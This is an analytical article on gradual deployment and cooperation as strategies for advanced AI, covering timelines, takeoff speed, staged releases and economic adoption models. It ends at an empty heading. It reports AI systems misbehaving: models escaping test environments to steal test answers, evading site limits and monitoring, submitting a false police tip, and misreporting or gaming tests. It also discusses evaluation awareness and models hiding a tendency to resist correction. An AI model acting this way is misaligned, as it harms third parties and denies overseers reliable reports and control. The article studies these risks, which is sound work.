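# Gradual deployment and cooperation as strategies for advanced AI under short and long timelines

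## Timelines, takeoff and the choice of pace

Gradual deployment means putting increasingly powerful AI systems into use in small steps and learning from each. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment. Supporters argue that small steps make the arrival of advanced AI safer and easier to absorb, especially if rival developers cooperate. Some add that the transition could even finish sooner this way. Critics doubt that companies will keep the steps small while racing each other, or that the benefits of delay outweigh its harms. Whether gradual deployment is a good strategy may also depend on how soon advanced AI arrives.

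A developer that can train a model stronger than any that now exists could build it and sell it to everyone at once, or release it in stages, first to a small group and later to the public. It could also wait, or seek an agreement under which its rivals wait too. A government has much the same options, along with the power to make others comply.

Companies and officials tried or discussed nearly all of this in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because US officials had found capabilities similar to those that had earlier led them to restrict two Anthropic models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a version of GPT-5.6 and a stronger unreleased model had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of another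 AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI then unilaterally paused part of its model development.

The idea of waiting together came up within days, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the statement in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. Pacing means deliberately moderating when developers build models above a given capability, and a pause is the extreme case. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, because competitive pressure keeps each company and country from doing so alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging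 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury responded to talk of a pause by saying "We can't pause," arguing that China would not.

### How soon and how fast

Two expectations shape most people's view of the choice of pace. The first, known as timelines, is how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, such as matching top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The second is how long takeoff will last, where takeoff is the period between an early milestone of advanced AI and a later one.

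Researchers pick different milestones for measuring takeoff, so their figures are often not comparable. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that even this slow version is extremely rapid by historical standards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead measures from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a worked example, this takes a year and a half if nobody slows down.

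Timelines can be short or long, and takeoff can be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Here, timelines are short if the milestone is a few years away and long if it is decades away. Takeoff is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes months.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Powerful systems appear soon, then improve over several years in which researchers, courts and employers can study each generation before the next. | Within a few years AI goes from useful assistant to better than any expert in a matter of months, while most institutions still follow rules written for the assistant. |
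| Long timelines | AI changes work over a generation or more, and people entering a profession can see much of the change coming. | Decades pass with modest change, and then a world that has had ample time to prepare meets systems it has never had the chance to examine. |

Short and long timelines are each compatible with a slow or a fast takeoff, but arguments about pace often wrongly assume that if advanced AI arrives soon, takeoff will be fast. AI could match human experts in 2028 and still take years to become much better than them. But timelines and takeoff speed may be related. One influential model, described below, implies that if advanced AI is easy to build, it will come early and takeoff will be short. OpenAI has argued the opposite, that shorter timelines favour a slower takeoff because less unused computing power will have accumulated. The disagreement matters because a developer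 that hurries now in the hope of a slower takeoff later is relying on OpenAI's argument.

### A continuous path can be a fast one

A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without jumps and sudden if it leaps, for instance because someone finds a much better method. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, though people tend to hear "continuous" as "slow". The best-known correction comes from Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

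The unit is tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. People often misreport this as "jobs", but AI might do the cognitive tasks in a plumber's work while the plumber keeps the job. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

Davidson reached the figure by treating takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software) needed to train the later AI. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, with anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. A rough calculation that counted only human investment gave a takeoff time of about eight years, and a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave twelve. When Davidson let AI take over part of the research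 and production that improve AI, the time fell to about five years. Davidson then ran the simulation thousands of times with inputs drawn from ranges instead of single best guesses. The median fell to roughly three years, partly because some draws made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5.

Progress is continuous in these runs. In the five-year version, effective compute grows ten-thousandfold, or about 17 percent a month on average. Someone watching from month to month would see steady improvement, and after five years AI would be able to do all the cognitive work that people now do.

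Davidson's simulation is best read as a historical forecast. Its inputs were judgments, and its median date for full automation was 2043. Davidson's own final estimate had the same three-year median as the simulation but a wider range, from about four months to twenty years. The framework also assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, so it cannot be evidence that progress will be continuous. It does show, more narrowly, that when small steps follow one another quickly enough, there is little time to learn from any of them.

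### Three speeds

Davidson's model leaves out the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. Many debates about pace similarly fail to distinguish how fast developers build stronger models, how fast they release them, and how fast a technology spreads through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention, which is called diffusion.

The three can advance at different speeds. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that, Nolan reported, OpenAI never meant to release. It was a frontier model and caused harm outside the company, though no customer had ever used it. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, can widen the gap between what a company has and what the public can use, because the company may use its best system to help build the next one while the public has something weaker. If capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories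 while diffusion stays slow, outsiders would see little change in the economy and few other signs of the progress until someone decides to deploy the models publicly.

Policies also differ in whether they affect how fast companies build models or how soon people can use them. When US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, access stopped but the models still existed. A proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, 70 percent in the example, to serving outside customers. That would slow work on new models while leaving plenty of capacity for people to use existing ones. Another of the group's proposals would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, so the public might get a new model before the company's researchers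 could use it to build its successor.

Many signatories of the July statement want this combination of rapid diffusion and slower growth at the frontier. In remarks collected in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the intended slowdown as a temporary reduction to a rate still much faster than today's. Some opponents want better medicine and science soon and see "pacing" as a threat to both. Part of this disagreement would disappear if each side specified the speed it meant. The rest would remain because the better medicine may come from stronger models, in which case slowing the frontier would also slow the benefits.

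### State risk, step risk and the lead

Knowing the kind of danger helps in judging whether going slowly reduces it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the standard distinction between kinds of danger in the book *Superintelligence*.

State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having a certain model in use. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as the standard example, because an impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029.

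Step risk is the danger that comes from taking a step, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It generally doesn't depend on how long the step takes.

A front-runner's lead here means how long it could stop advancing before its closest rival caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability but has a lead of about a year in this sense, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods that they would advance more slowly if American progress stopped.

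*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that spreading the same capability gains over more months adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, which complicates the case for delay. If using a model carries a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe, the cumulative chance is about 11 percent after one year and 21 percent after two. A pause adds no step risk while it lasts, but the danger from models already in use continues, and the risk of the postponed step remains.

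So delay alone does not make anyone safer in this accounting. It helps if people use the time to lower the danger per month or per step, for example through research on preventing misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most of the case for going slowly therefore depends on how much a month of such work reduces the danger, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this.

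A country that slows down alone has about as long as its lead before a rival overtakes it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States has about a year, and that an international agreement could extend this to years and perhaps decades. Gradual deployment and cooperation therefore belong in the same argument, because without cooperation a cautious developer may not have time to proceed gradually.

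### Where AI stands, and what gradualism claims

As of December 2026, American companies have the most advanced AI models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The best models prove open mathematical conjectures and find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's Claude models write the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. Testers have struggled to keep up. By August, METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, could not evaluate models' autonomy on tasks longer than about 13 hours, according to the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quoted. The companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Members of the AI Futures Project gave personal forecasts for the full automation of coding, with median dates between 2027 and 2030. Those dates fall firmly in the top row of the table above, but it is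 much less certain which column they belong in.

Against that background, the claim that gradual is better is really three claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

The claim that gradual deployment is safer means that reaching a given capability in small steps carries a lower total risk of catastrophe than reaching it in large ones. This total includes both the risk from each step and the risk that accumulates over time between steps. The claim would be wrong if developers learned little about the next model from small steps, or if the risk from the extra months of exposure outweighed the benefit of what they learned.

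The claim that gradual deployment is smoother means that it would cause less disruption, because workers, schools, security teams and legislators would face the change in stages they could handle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had this in mind when he said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A smooth rollout does not guarantee safety, because a company could release its products gradually while running a dangerous model on its own servers, and the public would notice nothing until something went wrong.

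The boldest claim for gradual deployment is that it brings the benefits of advanced AI into wide use sooner, even though each step takes longer, because careful steps avoid accidents, bans and public backlash that would cause longer delays. If so, restraint has almost no downside. Otherwise, gradualism may still be right, but its defenders have to show that the added safety justifies the delay, since a year's delay means that a patient waits a year longer for a drug AI would have found.

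## Learning from deployment

Whether gradual deployment is safer depends on how much people learn between steps. Supporters expect this learning to come from a feedback loop. A developer releases a model, and many people use it in ways its testers never tried. Some run into failures, and others look for ways to misuse it. The developer fixes the product, adds monitoring and changes how it trains the next model, while outside researchers publish faults and other organisations strengthen their defences. The next release builds on those lessons. Economists model this as accepting limited exposure to an unknown danger in order to learn about it.

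Learning from deployment makes later systems safer only if four conditions hold: someone who can act on a failure sees it, the failure is survivable, someone repairs it before the next deployment step, and stronger systems fail in similar ways, so that the lessons apply to them. A chatbot that invents legal citations meets all four conditions, because courts notice, the damage is limited, the developer can retrain the model within months, and the next chatbot will probably have the same weakness. A model that behaves well until it gets a chance to do irreversible damage might meet none.

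### OpenAI's argument

The best-known argument for learning from deployment is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that planning everything in advance would be very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It preferred to deploy each successive system and learn from running it, which would leave fewer situations where humanity has only one chance to get things right. This would also let people and governments adapt and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which implies that halting capability progress would also hold back safety research.

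In the essay, OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, though it gave no threshold. It expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if the transition began slowly. The loop would then have the least time to work when the systems were most dangerous, and OpenAI thought developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

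OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) restated the argument on a firmer premise, that AI progress is continuous. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden transformation, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasoned that if progress is sudden, developers can practice for AGI only by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. If progress is continuous, it argued, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

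Continuous progress supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because a company that releases a model every few months may make a large change in each release. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. Danger can also appear abruptly while capability rises smoothly, just as someone who gets slightly better at picking locks each week may open no doors for months and then open most of them.

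OpenAI conceded that it cannot tell for certain from earlier models how future ones will behave. For models too risky to release widely, it listed alternatives such as limiting access to trusted users or releasing only tools that the AI had developed.

### GPT-2 and the dispute over caution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Over nine months it released four versions in order of size, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. This was a form of staged release, though the term usually means giving one model to a small group first and widening access later.

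Research partners studied the models between releases. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The two middle versions scored 6.07 and 6.72, and the largest scored 6.91. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

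OpenAI could keep learning from its staged release of GPT-2 only because other developers held back. By August 2019, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and any of them could have ended the staged release by publishing a full-size copy. Stability AI also staged the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering it on a hosted service before publishing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

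OpenAI's 2025 statement gave GPT-2 as its example of outsized caution from when the company expected AGI to come suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped decide how to release the model, disputed this account on X. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, exactly as iterative deployment recommends, and that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden AGI.

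The 2019 documents support Brundage. They give misuse, detection and the credibility of the text as reasons for the delays, and OpenAI said at the time that a partner's findings could change its plans. It is harder to judge whether the caution was excessive, because little visible harm would be expected whether the model was harmless or the precaution worked.

Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Learning from deployment could contribute to this bias. A release that goes well counts as evidence against caution, but when a developer delays a release that would have gone badly, nobody learns that the delay prevented harm. A company that learns only from what it releases may therefore become steadily less careful until something goes wrong.

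### Two restricted releases in 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. In a test on Firefox, an earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted these results in April 2026, expected that the caution was justified this time, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention.

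In early April Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations under its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Help Net Security listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic still did not release the model publicly, saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

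The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with the earlier model two versions before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the position on May 22:

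| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that the checkers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers without a prior check, at the maintainers' request. The Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports across flaws of every severity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched so few and objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust data it would not release. Anthropic had already partly explained the low count, saying that most reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure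 and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that the reports were overloading maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Restricted access gave well-staffed organisations a useful head start but helped volunteers much less. Anthropic also learned from it that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and fixing them, which laboratory tests would probably not have shown. The company said it would shift its support accordingly. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the open-source maintainers had roughly that long to catch up.

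OpenAI's restricted release was shorter. On June 26 it gave its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the US government, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the preview as a test of whether the safeguards would limit misuse without obstructing legitimate work. OpenAI agreed to the preview at the government's request but did not want this kind of process to become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

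OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks.

The review stemmed from a June 2026 executive order that calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the order amounts to a licensing requirement in practice, although the order disclaims one. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman had told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer."

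Thirty days is long enough to look for dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, but too short to learn much about how a model affects schools, work or politics. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research of this kind takes several weeks to years. Outsiders may also learn little from the reviews. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not explain how the testing framework worked.

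### Failures that come to light late

Supporters of deployment are right that real use exposes problems that tests miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of the sessions, or roughly 170, and seriously evaded monitoring in about the same number. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

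Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. A developer that relied on these tests alone would have underestimated the models' safety, and other tests might overestimate it.

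The most alarming known failures of 2026, however, happened during testing, before any customer could have reported them. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had found three incidents by scanning its transcripts. In September it found a fourth, from January, that the scan had missed, PYMNTS reported.

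Anthropic made a further disclosure on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach gated data, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

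In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

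Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said their real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic therefore did discover the failures and change its practice in response, but the process was slow, and the public heard about it only because Anthropic chose to publish.

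Gradual public release is a weaker safeguard if a company first uses its strongest model internally for months, because outside researchers start learning about the model only after it has done some of its riskiest work. Defenders of gradual release can answer that internal use is itself a small first step, and that a company can monitor its staff's use more closely than the public's. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. These answers are less convincing because outsiders can't check what the company sees, and six months is a long time in AI development.

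### Limiting the damage and fixing it in time

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. Society could tolerate this when the worst likely result was embarrassing text. But if a model can write working attacks on common software, criminals could do severe damage before the developer learns enough to stop them.

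Restricted access reduces the danger but also reduces what the developer learns. Fifty organisations securing their own software will not reveal how a criminal gang would use the same model. The GPT-5.6 partners could show whether the safeguards got in the way of honest work, but they had no reason to try to break the safeguards. OpenAI tried to fill this gap with its own models, which used over 700,000 hours of AI-chip time to look for ways past the safeguards, and with human experts who did the same. This is a reasonable substitute for real attackers, though OpenAI acknowledged that no evaluation covers every attack or use. As models become more dangerous, developers have to rely more on such substitutes and less on learning from deployment.

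In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) argued that OpenAI was not leaving time to fix problems between releases. He wrote that a developer that took gradualism seriously would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander considered OpenAI gradualist only in that it did not do all its research in secret and release everything at once.

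Alexander also tried to construct OpenAI's best reply. Researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones, so a front-runner might hurry now and use its lead to slow down later, when there are dangerous models to study. Hurrying might also leave less room for a sudden jump in capability. And a frightening but limited accident could warn companies and governments of the risk and lead them to cooperate years before the greatest danger.

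Alexander doubted all of this. Rivals had quickly matched every earlier lead, and safety researchers said they were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also requires companies and governments to behave better later, when more money and power are at stake.

Events in 2026 support the complaint about repairs. Anthropic counted its 75 patches on May 22. It had already deployed newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by June 12, when export controls forced it to withdraw them. The fire alarm argument has somewhat more support. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause some of its work, though the US Treasury rejected a wider pause. A larger accident might produce a stronger response, but anyone relying on one has to assume that it will be large enough to change policy without being too large to survive.

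### Whether the lessons carry over

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more basic objection in comments on a draft of OpenAI's 2023 essay that Altman had shared. Soares did not think deploying weak systems would help with problems that must be solved on the first try, and he expected sharp changes that continuous deployment would not smooth out.

A model that would resist correction if it could has good reason to cooperate while it is too weak to succeed, so its developers see a long record of good behaviour. The first version strong enough to succeed is also the first that they cannot correct. More releases before that point would lengthen the record without giving better evidence of whether the model would resist once it could.

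Soares also pointed out that deployment is only one way to learn. Developers could study the inner workings of the models they already have, and Soares believed that a halt in capabilities would leave many years of such safety research to do. OpenAI's position is that theory has a poor record of predicting AI, so developers have to test their ideas against reality. Studying an existing model is also empirical work, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ over whether developers need a stronger model to learn the next useful thing or only more time with the current one, and the researchers Alexander spoke to mostly wanted more time.

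Recent incidents offer some evidence that warning signs appear early. In its September assessment, Anthropic described editing a transcript to make it clearer that a target was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of causing harm. The failure was serious, but people could survive and study it. The models never tried to hide evidence, and Anthropic thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An optimist can reasonably say that learning from deployment should work this way, with faults appearing while the model is still fairly open about what it is doing.

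It is uncertain whether that openness will last. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and found that in 43 percent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models and criticises Anthropic for not estimating how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

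A model can recognise that it is being tested without being deceptive. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents that they were under evaluation, their performance did not change significantly. It improved when the agents were given a correct description of what the evaluation measured, and worsened when the description was false. Still, if a model is better at recognising tests, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will act outside them.

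Lessons about the people using AI are the most likely to carry over to the next model. Fraudsters will want much the same things from it, and overworked maintainers will still be short of time. Lessons about a model's aims are less reliable, because the next model may be better at detecting when it is being observed.

### When no single step looks harmful

Even a loop that met all four conditions could miss a danger that no single release causes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future through a long series of sensible decisions, without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to give people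 what they want.

If a company replaces its accountants with AI, saves money and gets accurate accounts, a developer looking for failures would record a success. But if most companies do the same in most occupations, governments may come to depend on taxes from a few AI-run businesses and listen less to voters. Those businesses can use their wealth to influence politics, and politicians can then make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect such effects to reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them.

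One objection is that people would notice falling wages or disappearing jobs while they could still vote, and that AI systems that faithfully served their users could help them organise. A gradual transition would also give them longer to respond than a sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues counter that a firm or country that refuses to replace people will lose ground to those that replace them, and that people's ability to respond shrinks as they lose influence.

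The argument is conceptual and does not establish how likely this outcome is, but it does identify a kind of harm that incident reports leave out. To catch it, somebody would have to track figures such as the share of national income that goes to workers, and decide in advance how far they could fall before governments stepped in.

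## Economic models of how fast to roll out a risky technology

Economists who model the pace of adoption distinguish two ways of learning whether a new technology is harmful. People learn by doing when they use the technology and see what goes wrong, and they learn by waiting when evidence, such as laboratory results, arrives over time regardless of how much the technology is used. Learning by doing exposes people to harm that may be permanent, while learning by waiting means forgoing what the technology would have produced in the meantime. The right pace depends largely on which of the two would reveal a particular harm.

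### An invented example

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, full use brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If it is harmful, it brings no benefits, and full use causes an irreversible loss of 1,000. A one-year pilot at a tenth of the scale brings a tenth of the benefit or loss. These numbers are invented, and the calculation gives later benefits the same weight as earlier ones.

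| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full use now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = **−10** |
| Wait a year, learn the truth for free, then use it fully only if it is safe | 0.9 × 90 = **81** |
| Run a pilot that reveals the truth, then use it fully only if it is safe | 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 100 = **71.9** |
| Run a pilot that teaches nothing because the harm appears only at full scale, then use it fully | 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 1,000 = **−18.1** |

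Never using the technology is worth zero, so full use now is worse on average than never using it, but learning the truth first makes the expected value positive. Waiting beats the pilot here only because one year is enough to learn the truth. Each further year of waiting lowers its expected value by 9. If learning the truth took two years, waiting would be worth 72, about the same as the pilot, and if it took three, the pilot would be clearly better.

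The pilot in the last row is worse than no pilot, because it gives up most of a year's benefits and then leads to the same gamble. Someone who knew that the harm appears only at full scale would do better to stay at a tenth of that scale for all ten years, which is worth 9. But in this example, even a pilot that detects the harm only slightly more than 20 percent of the time is better than never using the technology.

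### When waiting is enough

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. In a disaster, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, much as a language model that writes better also writes better disinformation.

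Their key assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

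A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the sector could not switch back and by the value of everything it would then lose. Sectors that could do little damage should switch first. The others follow as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster. The most dangerous sectors lose output by waiting, but they learn just as much as they would by switching.

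In the illustration, half the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the best transition takes about 40 years when the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 percent.

A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large, because the damage, once it starts, continues and grows as fast as the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year. At that rate, damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, while damage that grows by 3.8 percent adds up to 500 times. Faster growth also places more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years of delay lose a smaller share of it. If the damage is smaller than the output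 the technology brings, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would delay adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the government bars high-damage sectors from using the technology until the risk is low enough.

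The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they leave aside how much growth could justify a risk of extinction. Their conclusion also depends on their assumption about learning. They acknowledge that early use might itself teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that case to later work.

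### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines that case and finds that it generally favours faster adoption. In the 2024 manuscript, a planner decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the extent of use. Using AI at a tenth of full scale therefore gives a 10 percent chance of discovery, while a planner who waits for a period learns nothing.

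If the planner can reverse the decision, the best choice is either to use AI fully from the start or not to use it at all, because wider use reveals more and the planner can stop if AI proves harmful. Suppose there are two periods that count equally, and the harm in each would be five times the benefit. A planner who could learn nothing should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. Learning raises that limit to 33 percent. At 25 percent, for example, the planner expects to lose a quarter of one period's benefit in the first period but to gain three quarters of it in the second, because AI stays in use only if it has proved safe.

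If the decision is irreversible, the results are closer to the usual idea of gradual deployment. An optimistic planner, who expects more benefit than harm, may begin at less than full scale to avoid committing to a mistake. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise never begin, may allow some use to learn from it.

Gans also considers the case where a laboratory can find the harm without real-world use of AI. The prospect of learning then gives no reason to hurry or delay if adoption is reversible, but an optimist should wait if it is irreversible, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The two models therefore differ mainly on the factual question of whether harm can be found without use, and the answer may vary from harm to harm.

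Two further assumptions in Gans's reversible case favour speed. Any harm that people discover is found within a single period, and stopping use ends the damage. If a harm took ten years to notice, a full-scale rollout would do ten years of damage. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for general readers, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. That advice fits the irreversible case better, because a small experiment is never the best choice in the reversible case.

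### Which risks fit which case

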